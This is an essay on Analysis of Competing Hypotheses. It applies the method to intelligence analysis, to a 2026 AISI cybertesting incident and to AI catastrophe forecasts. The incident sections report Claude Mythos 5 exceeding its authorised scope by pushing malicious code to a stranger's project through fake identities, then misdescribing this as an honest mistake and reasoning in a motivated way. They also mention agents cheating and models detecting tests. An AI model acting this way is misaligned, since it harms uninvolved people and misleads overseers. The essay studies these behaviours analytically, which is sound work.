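Averaging the corrected answers of several analysts reduced the error further. With all 50, it fell from the original 23 points to 9, a 61% reduction. Most of the gain came from the first few people, and the benefit of adding one more was no longer statistically significant beyond a group of three.

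But averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. A random answer might give Acanda 60% one time and 5% the next, but over many answers every tribe's average approaches 25%, so averaging removes the largest errors even when nobody knows anything. Averaging did bring out some real knowledge, because the analysts' average got better at putting the tribes in the right order as the group grew, which random answers cannot do. Even so, the 50 analysts together were only about as accurate as the population shares alone.

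The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose probabilities were more coherent, but this worked slightly less well than a plain average. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) later supported such weighting in general but found that it sometimes reduces accuracy, especially in its more extreme forms. A plain average seems safer for a small group.

Training can also help if it teaches the right calculation. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a short lesson in organising and combining information. They learned to divide an imagined population into groups and count the people in each, much as in the clinic example with 1,000 visitors. Afterwards their probabilities were closer to those from Bayes' theorem, and the share who always chose the hypothesis they had rated as more probable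 rose from 53% to 83%. Mandel tested them immediately, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement lasted. The evidence for this lesson is still better than the evidence for half a day of ACH training.

### Whether artificial problems are a fair test

Defenders of ACH can object that intelligence officers do not receive a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages for every item of evidence. The truth serum also ruled out deception, and participants did not have to think of a missing hypothesis, as was true in several of the bias experiments.

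The researchers replied that real problems are harder, so there is no reason to expect ACH to help with them when it failed on an easier one. This does not quite follow, because a matrix might help only when there is too much evidence to remember, just as a shopping list is more useful for thirty items than for three. The analysts had only 12 attributes on a single page, so they had little need of a memory aid.

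The objection is weaker for the later steps, because analysts with real problems also have to combine the marks, allow for how common each explanation is and turn the result into a probability. ACH users did poorly at these steps even when given the exact numbers, and vaguer evidence would not make them easier. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on the matrix for probabilities, but only weak evidence about its value for finding hypotheses and checking assumptions.

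Agencies also use the name ACH for different procedures. Dhami and colleagues point out that the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook tells analysts to estimate how likely each item would be under each hypothesis, score it from 0 (below 10%) to 4 (above 75%), and add up the scores. Using likelihoods is an improvement, but they need to be multiplied rather than added. Suppose two independent items have likelihoods of 1% and 90% under one hypothesis and 20% each under another. The first hypothesis scores 4 and the second 2. Multiplying gives 0.9% and 4%, so if the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the second is now more than four times as probable.

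*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, a 2018 article, argues that some officials are probably wrong to claim that an imperfect technique is better than none. The trial offers some support for this, since the analysts without ACH did at least as well as those who used it. The article also concedes that methods that succeed in forecasting tournaments may not work as well in practice.

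The case for averaging judgments outside the laboratory is promising but unsettled. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that a prediction market, in which US intelligence analysts traded on the outcomes of events, produced more accurate forecasts than conventional analysis of the same questions. In a commentary, Mandel (2019) advised readers to be somewhat sceptical about whether the market was more accurate and whether combining many people's judgments was the reason, although he had recommended that agencies look closely at such methods.

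### Language models and the method

A language model can fill in a large matrix in minutes. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether structured techniques improve what such models produce. The researchers gave 15 models 988 cases from sources such as research papers, company filings and accident reports, with the conclusions removed, and asked them to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did this once unaided and once with a library of 12 techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into ratings like those used in chess.

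Nine models were rated higher with the techniques and six lower, and the average change was almost zero. Zhong and colleagues found little relation overall between a model's strength and its gain, although Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58. In some of the runs they inspected, the model worked out several explanations but left most of them out of its final answer.

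The type of case seems to matter. In accident investigations, where a model could submit several hypotheses, 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques, and the average gain was 38 points. In biomedical cases, which called for a single hypothesis, 13 of the 15 did worse, and the average loss was 34 points. This is roughly what one would expect of techniques designed to compare many explanations.

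These results provide little evidence about ACH in particular, because the models chose among 12 techniques and could combine them. The ratings also measure how good the hypotheses looked to a judge, and do not test probabilities. The judge's overall ranking of the models agreed closely with that of human experts, though less closely in the biomedical cases.

Evron (2026), in *Adversary Brains*, goes much further, proposing that language models run ACH continuously over thousands of hypotheses about computer hackers, but reports no detection or error rates on real data. In tests of *Analytica* (2026), a different method that has language models reason from separate propositions, accuracy rose by about 16% on average with a linear rule for combining them and by about 4% with a simple logical rule. As with the 50 analysts, how the evidence was combined made a large difference. Nobody appears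 to have run the equivalent test for ACH, in which models would use inconsistency scores on some problems with known answers and likelihoods on others.

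## A matrix for an AI incident that has already happened

Heuer's analysts often had to explain a government's behaviour from evidence that the government could have arranged. People who investigate AI incidents have a similar problem, because the reasoning an AI model writes out as it works may be wrong about why it acted. Unlike analysts of Iraq, though, they can run the event again.

### The incident and four explanations

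In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

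In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project unrelated to the test, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news account of the later investigations, Mythos 5 had first tried permitted methods and failed. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again.

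In its notes, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This could mean that the model believed everything was simulated. An analyst using ACH would also consider at least three other explanations: the model recognised that its target might be real and carried on, it did not consider harm at all, or the test's design would have led any capable model to do the same.

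### How AISI replayed the attack

The most useful evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's follow-up experiments. When a model works on a task for longer than its memory allows, it writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers produced a summary for the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so nothing the model did reached a real person. In separate runs, they gave the model the same edited summary and asked it about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

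The edits consisted of up to 16 clarifications, such as that the attack would have consequences for real people and that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets. The researchers also replaced the word "personas" with "people". They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall as they added more, and with all 16 the model continued the attack in every replay. But its answers to questions changed, and after about four clarifications it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

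### A first matrix

The table below uses the marks from the ACH software. The ratings are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Evidence | H1: It believed everything was simulated | H2: It recognised the target might be real and carried on | H3: It did not consider harm | H4: The test would have drawn the same conduct from any capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1. In some runs, the task appeared to have no permitted solution | N | N | N | C |
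| E2. Five of the seven models did nothing of the kind | N | N | N | II |
| E3. In replays, learning that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate | II | C | C | N |
| E4. Asked separately, the model often said the attack would harm real people | C | C | C | N |
| E5. Newer Claude models attacked less and more often suspected a test | N | N | N | I |

The missing solution (E1) was a possible cause of the conduct rather than a sign of it, so it is weaker evidence for the fourth hypothesis than it looks. Some prompts mistakenly barred the model from the part of the network it needed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with this mistake. To find out how much the mistake mattered, an analyst has to compare runs with and without it. UK AISI found that agents also took unauthorised actions in some runs where they had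 the instructions they needed. The mistake probably made the conduct more likely but was not necessary for it.

In the row on the other models (E2), five models never acted without permission in a combined 44 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If each of the 44 runs had the same 21% chance, the probability of seeing no incident would be about 1 in 30,000. But GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission in one of 35 runs, and at that rate the probability would be 28%. The row is therefore strong evidence against the claim that any capable model would behave like Mythos 5, but very weak evidence against the claim that most would occasionally act without permission. The 1 in 30,000 figure is too extreme because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and reused.

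E3 and E4 have to be read together. E4 alone does not distinguish among the first three hypotheses. A model that had honestly believed the maintainer was simulated would change its answer on learning otherwise, and a model that never considered harm would change its answer once somebody asked. Under Heuer's fourth step, an analyst comparing only these three hypotheses would delete the row. But without E4, a defender of H1 could explain the continued attack by saying that Mythos 5 had not taken in the clarifications.

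Suppose, with invented numbers, that under H1 there is a 30% chance that the clarifications have no effect on the attack rate, because the model might overlook them. If the model's answers show that it understood them, that chance might drop to 5%. The matrix cannot record this dependence between the two rows.

E5 combines two findings with opposite implications for H4. If newer models attack less because their developers trained them better, the test does not produce the same conduct in every capable model. If they attack less because they recognise the test, they might still attack in a situation they believed was real. Any clean safety test result has this problem. The mark against H4 is therefore weak.

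With medium grades for every row, the inconsistency scores are 2 for H1, 0 for H2, 0 for H3 and 3 for H4. H4 does not compete with the other hypotheses, so an analyst who rejected it first because of its score would be making a mistake.

### Separating the two questions

The first three hypotheses concern how Mythos 5 treated the possibility of harm, while the fourth concerns how other models would have behaved in its place. H2 and H4 could therefore both be true. Perhaps any capable model would have attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. An analyst could give H2 a probability of 70% and H4 a probability of 60% without contradiction. Rescaling them to 54% and 46% to make them sum to 100% would wrongly treat evidence for one as evidence against the other.

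The same confusion can affect who gets the blame. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026), the public summary of the research, treats the model's failure to respect its limits as one contributing factor, and also says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI could be at fault for leaving internet access open, and Mythos 5 could also have reasoned badly.

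The solution is to make a separate table for each question. For the question about other models, the hypotheses might be that capable models attack at about the same rate, that many attack sometimes but Mythos 5 does so much more often, and that only Mythos 5 attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues tested these hypotheses directly by putting eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges, repeating each at least twice. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

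| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The middle hypothesis fits best, but the zeros need careful interpretation. When GPT-5.5 held back, its main reason in its written reasoning was that the attack would be hard to carry out, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the attack were easier. Some of the five models with clean records in July may also have lacked the skill to get as far as Mythos 5 did, and we can't tell which ones from the incident count. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

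### Redrawing the other columns

The question about Mythos 5's reasoning also needs better columns. "It believed everything was simulated" covers both an honest mistake and motivated reasoning, in which the model adopted the belief because it wanted to finish the task. The two beliefs should respond differently to evidence.

The list also omits the possibility that Mythos 5 assumed the exercise covered the maintainer. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during other cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers replayed the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

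The new table has five columns, and the rows now include what Mythos 5 wrote when AISI asked it whether the maintainer was real. The totals count one point for each I and two for each II.

| Evidence | Honest mistake | Motivated reasoning | Recklessness: knew the target might be real and carried on | Assumed permission | Inattention: did not consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack rate did not fall with 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was out of scope | II | C | C | I | C |
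| Asked separately, it usually said the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope | C | I | C | I | C |
| Its bad arguments all favoured "simulated", and it made more of them as the attack went on | II | CC | I | I | N |
| It wrote about real-world harm in 40% of the simulated challenges in which it attacked | N | N | C | N | I |
| Inconsistency score | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The third row rests on a list of 15 invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues compiled. Most are mistakes about diagnosticity. In the most common one, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file is about equally likely whether the maintainer was a person or a planted agent. Mythos 5 also cited the project's match with the theme of the exercise, but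 it had found the project by searching for that theme, so the project would have matched whether or not the testers had planted it. In other answers it argued that a legitimate exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. That is true, but it shows the maintainer was simulated only if the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in dispute.

An honest but careless reasoner should make some bad arguments for each conclusion, but the researchers found none for the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Less capable Claude models also made fewer bad arguments, so lack of ability does not explain the pattern. However, the researchers judged which arguments were invalid, and a reader who disagreed about several would have to give this row less weight.

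They also checked whether Mythos 5 had learned anything during the replays that justified its growing insistence that the maintainer was simulated. They gave Claude Opus 5 the results of the model's actions in 25 replays, without its reasoning. They told Opus 5 to ignore the prior and judge only the likelihood ratio of the results, comparing a maintainer who was connected to the task with one who wasn't. Opus 5 judged that the results were evidence against a connection in 18 replays, evidence for a connection in one, and neutral in six. Opus 5 had made some of the same invalid arguments as Mythos 5 when asked about the maintainer, so its own bias would probably have pushed it toward finding a connection.

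The bad arguments and the growing insistence share a row because both come from the model's answers to the same kind of question. Listing them separately would count the same evidence twice.

The table makes an honest mistake unlikely and counts fairly heavily against assumed permission. The other three explanations tie, which may be the right result because they can be true of different moments. As the attack continued in replays with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. It might have begun recklessly and then found reasons to think that the attack was harmless. To make the columns mutually exclusive, the analyst has to ask about one moment, such as when the model was about to submit the code.

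A complete table would also have a column for the hypothesis that Mythos 5 had some aim beyond the task, which would matter much more than the others for the risk of catastrophe. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task, but found the question difficult to analyse. In Heuer's terms, the hypothesis of a hidden aim is unproven rather than disproved.

### What the investigators concluded

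AISI and Anthropic published their findings on the same day in October 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, and that its conduct during the task was inconsistent with its answers to questions. They suggested that its training might carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but could not test this because they had no access to the training process. The matrix supports their rejection of an honest mistake as the explanation more firmly than their choice of motivated reasoning, because recklessness and inattention fit the evidence equally well. They also found that Mythos 5 wrote nothing about harm in many of its attacks, which is consistent with inattention.

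Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". None of the hypotheses in the matrix's columns is about dishonesty, but how well the word fits depends partly on which of them is correct. Inventing identities to deceive someone is part of the exercise if that person is a character in it, but not if they may be real.

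The two organisations agreed that newer models attacked less, but not on why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. In Anthropic's September investigation, adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is some evidence for Anthropic's view. That test did not measure attacks, so the disagreement remains open.

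Anthropic had already changed its mind once about a similar case. In July it announced that models in three of the other incidents had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. This was the first explanation that fitted, and the evidence was that the models kept writing it. After replaying the incidents and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic withdrew the claim in September and concluded that the reasoning was biased. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the model said it believed. A matrix drawn up in July might have helped by prompting someone to ask how likely a model would be to write "this is a simulation" under each explanation, since a model looking for an excuse would write it too. But it was mainly the new experiments that settled the matter.

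### Designing a diagnostic row

In most of Heuer's problems, analysts search for evidence that happens to distinguish between the hypotheses. When investigators can rerun an AI model, they can choose experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results.

Recklessness and inattention tie in the table, but an investigator could try to separate them by replaying the incident and requiring the model to write down who would be affected before each step. A model that had simply not considered harm should now often stop, while a reckless one should usually continue. If, for example, the model would continue 20% of the time under inattention and 90% under recklessness, one replay in which it continued would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of recklessness, and three would have a combined ratio of about 91 if they were independent. XenoSpectrum's account of the investigations also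 reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that an attack almost never stopped once it had begun. Inattention may therefore have mattered more at the start than later.

An investigator can separate motivated reasoning from an honest mistake by showing the same evidence to a copy of the model that has no task to finish. Anthropic did this for another incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Copies that saw each result in isolation were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. Motivated reasoning predicts this difference better than an honest mistake does, though the copies also lacked the earlier context that might have misled the original.

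AISI also tried adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 replays. This result would add little to the matrix, because nearly every explanation predicts that an explicit order will usually work. It still matters for safety because the order had far more effect than 16 facts about who would be hurt.

The wording of a question can also change a row of the matrix. When AISI asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models in its main comparison said it would and often attacked anyway. When it asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. An investigator who asked only one of these questions might judge the other three of those six models differently depending on which one it was.

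Replays are simulations, and a model that correctly recognizes this may act differently than it would on the real internet. In just 9% of replay runs, Mythos 5 considered whether its results were simulated, so this probably did not distort its results much. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of the simulated challenges that its results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

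Replays that begin from the same summary also share any errors in it, so 25 replays are not 25 independent pieces of evidence. AISI's replays began when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, so they are better evidence about why it continued than about why it chose a stranger's project. To study that choice, investigators would have to restart the model from a point before it began searching for a way out of the exercise.

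## A matrix for AI catastrophe scenarios

An analyst who asks whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040 cannot replay events, as AISI could with Mythos 5's attack. The analyst has to rely on existing evidence and on assumptions about how technology spreads and how well people can control it. Heuer's Iraqi example was also a forecast, so the procedure still applies. But these hypotheses describe the future of the whole world, and they overlap unless the analyst defines them carefully.

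### The question and the columns

The question for this matrix is what will have happened by the end of 2040. Here, an "AI catastrophe" is an event that could not have happened without AI and that either kills at least a tenth of humanity or creates a hold on power that people cannot undo.

The analyst also needs a cutoff between fast and ordinary progress. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by forecasters who disagree sharply about the long run, gives one. They agree that AI will not have been a normal technology if companies develop and deploy strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) within a decade, which puts the cutoff at 2035. They define strong AGI as AI systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper.

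| Column | What has happened by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| Normal technology | No AI catastrophe, and no strong AGI by the end of 2035 |
| Control kept | No AI catastrophe, although strong AGI arrived by the end of 2035 |
| Control lost | Strong AGI arrived by the end of 2035, and AI systems acting against their operators' wishes caused the first AI catastrophe |
| Misuse | People who used AI to do harm or seize power caused the first AI catastrophe |
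| Something else | The first AI catastrophe had any other cause |

The word "first" makes the columns mutually exclusive. If terrorists kill a billion people with an AI-designed virus in 2031 and AI systems seize power in 2036, that future belongs in the misuse column.

With this rule, the "control lost" figure is the chance that misaligned systems cause the first catastrophe, which is lower than the chance that they ever cause one. The figure can also rise when the world becomes safer. Suppose misuse stands at 6% and control lost at 4%, and better vaccines halve the chance of misuse. The 3 points removed from misuse must move to other columns. Because AI systems would have escaped control later in some of those futures, "control lost" might rise to 4.2% although AI has become no more dangerous.

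Some futures still fall between columns. Someone might order an AI system to start a war and then lose control of it. The analyst can settle such cases by intent, counting the harm as misuse if a person wanted it. A harder case comes from AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a committee of company leaders and officials directs a superintelligent system loyal to them and uses its power in a way largely good for the world. One analyst might say that people kept control. But Rodriguez and Cox, in a 2026 post, describe the scenario's outcome as an irreversible concentration of power or human extinction. Under the definition above, the committee's takeover is a catastrophe that people caused.

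A deliberate slowdown is another awkward case. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. If the deal also delayed strong AGI past 2035, this future would count as normal technology, even though governments had held back a technology that could have moved much faster. An analyst who thinks such a deal is likely should split the normal technology column.

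### Why "AI catastrophe" should not be one column

"Control lost" and "misuse" should be separate hypotheses, even though people usually quote a single probability of catastrophe, because the same item can be strong evidence for one and evidence against the other. Suppose investigators document several cases of AI systems secretly working against their operators. An analyst might give this evidence a likelihood of 0.8 under control lost, 0.4 under normal technology and 0.2 under misuse, because people who misuse AI need systems that obey them.

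The likelihood under a merged column is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by the relative probabilities of the two kinds of catastrophe.

| Control lost : misuse | Merged likelihood | Compared with 0.4 under normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | Favours catastrophe by 1.25 to 1 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.40 | Favours neither |
| 1 : 9 | 0.26 | Favours normal technology by 1.5 to 1 |

Two analysts could therefore agree on every likelihood and still disagree about whether the cases make catastrophe more or less probable, because they use different weights. A merged column does not show those weights.

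The weights also change as evidence arrives. Starting from equal weights, the first item makes control lost four times as probable as misuse. A second, independent item with the same likelihoods then has a merged likelihood of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. An analyst who entered 0.5 again would calculate that the two items favour catastrophe by 1.6 to 1 instead of the correct 2.1 to 1. With separate columns for control lost and misuse, the analyst can use 0.8 and 0.2 both times and add the two probabilities at the end.

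### Two camps and a failed search for disagreement

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over coding and then AI research. Each generation helps build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the company soon has systems far more capable than any person.

Two weeks later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They compare AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners had to rebuild their factories and reorganise their workers first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons, however fast the models improve. They also think people can keep AI systems under control without first solving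 alignment, the problem of training AI to have the goals its developers intend. In a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

The main dispute is about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because errors on real roads are dangerous and each round of learning was slow. The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If people can learn from so little experience, future AI systems might too, and AI companies could use them for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adapt. Both arguments seem right as far as they go, but the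 example of teenagers shows only that fast learning is possible, not when AI will be capable of it.

The camps disagree even about the present, so an analyst who entered "doctors are adopting AI quickly" as a row in the matrix would already be taking a side. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

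In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. There, Thomas Larsen from the AI 2027 team, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future that events might settle within a few years. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and Larsen, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Kapoor and Narayanan revised it until it represented their views.

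Forecasters in both camps agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". They also agreed that AI systems would remain misaligned, often in ways that tests do not detect, and that nobody should give current systems control of critical infrastructure.

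The AI 2027 team agreed about 2029 "only barely". At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. People can agree on what will probably happen and still give an unlikely event very different probabilities. Suppose an AI 2027 supporter gives strong AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2029 and a normal-technology supporter gives it 1%. Both think it probably will not arrive by then. If it does, the likelihood ratio is 20 in favour of the AI 2027 view, and if it does not, the ratio is only about 1.2 (99/80) in favour of normal technology. Several years without strong AGI would therefore move a fair-minded analyst only a little, but its arrival before 2029 could settle much of the dispute.

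### Ten rows of evidence

The table has nine items of current evidence and one assumption.

Three items concern progress. The first is that by late 2026, AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. The second is that AI systems found important new mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the core algorithm with no human input. The third is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable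 5.2.

A fourth item points the other way. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues asked researchers with two unpublished AI papers to write down the questions their papers answered. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the researchers unambiguously rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using the models. The test covered only two papers, and the researchers knew they were reviewing work written by AI.

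Two items concern misbehaviour. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), in which Gray Swan, a security startup, tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other is Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project.

Two items of evidence concern people who might misuse AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without AI help. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported, according to CyberScoop, that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented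 nearly all of those it had seen.

The ninth item is that no AI catastrophe has happened. The last row is Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that AI will spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

### The table as each camp might fill it in

Neither camp has published such a table, and the ratings below are illustrative. The scoring is the same as for Mythos 5. A supporter of AI 2027 might fill in the table like this.

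| Evidence | Normal technology | Control kept | Control lost | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI largely solved many hard benchmarks | C | C | C | C |
| AI found important new mathematics | I | C | C | C |
| Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% | I | C | C | C |
| Reviewers rejected both of the agents' research papers | C | N | N | N |
| Agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | C | I | C | N |
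| Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project | C | I | C | N |
| AI did not help novices in the biology trial | N | N | N | N |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks rose | C | C | C | CC |
| No AI catastrophe so far | C | C | C | C |
| Assumption: AI will spread over decades | N | N | N | N |
| Inconsistency score | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This analyst gives the rejected papers little weight because there were only two, ignores the biology trial because the models were from mid-2025, and rejects the assumption about decades. A supporter of the normal-technology view might fill in the same rows as follows.

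| Evidence | Normal technology | Control kept | Control lost | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI largely solved many hard benchmarks | C | C | C | C |
| AI found important new mathematics | C | C | C | C |
| Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% | I | C | C | C |
| Reviewers rejected both of the agents' research papers | C | I | I | N |
| Agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | C | C | C | N |
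| Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project | C | C | C | N |
| AI did not help novices in the biology trial | C | N | N | I |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks rose | C | C | C | C |
| No AI catastrophe so far | C | C | C | C |
| Assumption: AI will spread over decades | C | II | II | N |
| Inconsistency score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

This analyst does not count the mathematics as evidence against normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if models improve quickly, so they wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. The Remote Labor Index is harder for them to dismiss because it consists of real work, and they have long objected that benchmarks don't resemble real work.

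### What the two tables reveal

Misuse ties for the lowest score in both tables, although neither camp treats it as the likeliest future. The misuse column gives no date for strong AGI, so evidence about the speed of progress cannot contradict it. Heuer's table has a similar hypothesis, "some minor terrorist actions", which little evidence could contradict. Both tables also lack a row for how rare catastrophes are, which is the main reason to think misuse is less likely than its score suggests. The tables leave out "something else" because nobody can say what evidence would be surprising under it, so it would score zero, even lower than misuse. An analyst should estimate its probability separately.

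The evidence about progress bears mostly on whether AI is a normal technology. Every progress row has the same mark under control kept and control lost. Suppose an analyst starts with 60% for normal technology, 20% for control kept, 15% for control lost and 5% for misuse, then sees an item that is twice as likely under the two fast columns as under the others. Control lost rises from 15% to 22%, and control kept rises from 20% to 30%. The chance of losing control of strong AGI, if it arrives, stays at three in seven. It is therefore correct to become more worried because of a mathematical proof, but the proof is not evidence that control would fail if strong AGI arrived.

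The progress rows also share one main cause, the increase in model capability, so the earlier rule for dependent rows applies and limits how strong their combined evidence can be. Suppose the chance of rapid improvement in 2026 was 90% under the fast columns and 40% under normal technology. Suppose also that each of the three progress items had a 90% chance of appearing if improvement was rapid and a 20% chance if it was not. Each item then favours fast progress by 1.7 to 1. Multiplying the three ratios gives 5.2 to 1, but the correct combined ratio is 2.2 to 1. Adding more benchmarks could never raise it above 90/40, or 2.25.

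The dispute therefore depends heavily on the 40% figure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. If the figure were 80%, evidence of progress could favour the fast columns by at most 1.1 to 1. This position is coherent, but its supporters cannot treat slow progress as strong evidence for it either.

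Only the cheating rates and the Mythos 5 attack help distinguish the columns where people keep control of AI from those where they lose it, and only in the AI 2027 supporter's table. Even there they are weak evidence. Both camps had predicted that AI systems would misbehave, so some misbehaviour by 2026 was almost certain under every column. The two rows probably also share a cause, since developers train agents to complete tasks and some agents learn to do so by forbidden means. And the rows are mostly about whether AI systems try to break rules, whereas the columns differ on whether people can stop them, as a human reviewer did in the Mythos 5 case.

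The row for no catastrophe so far does almost nothing to distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose a misuse catastrophe was going to happen between April 2025 and the end of 2040 and was equally likely in each of those 189 months. Twenty of those months had passed by the end of November 2026, so the chance of seeing no catastrophe by then was 89%. The chance was 100% under "normal technology", so the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. The ratio would be even closer to 1 for "control lost", because nobody expected misaligned AI to take over before strong AGI existed.

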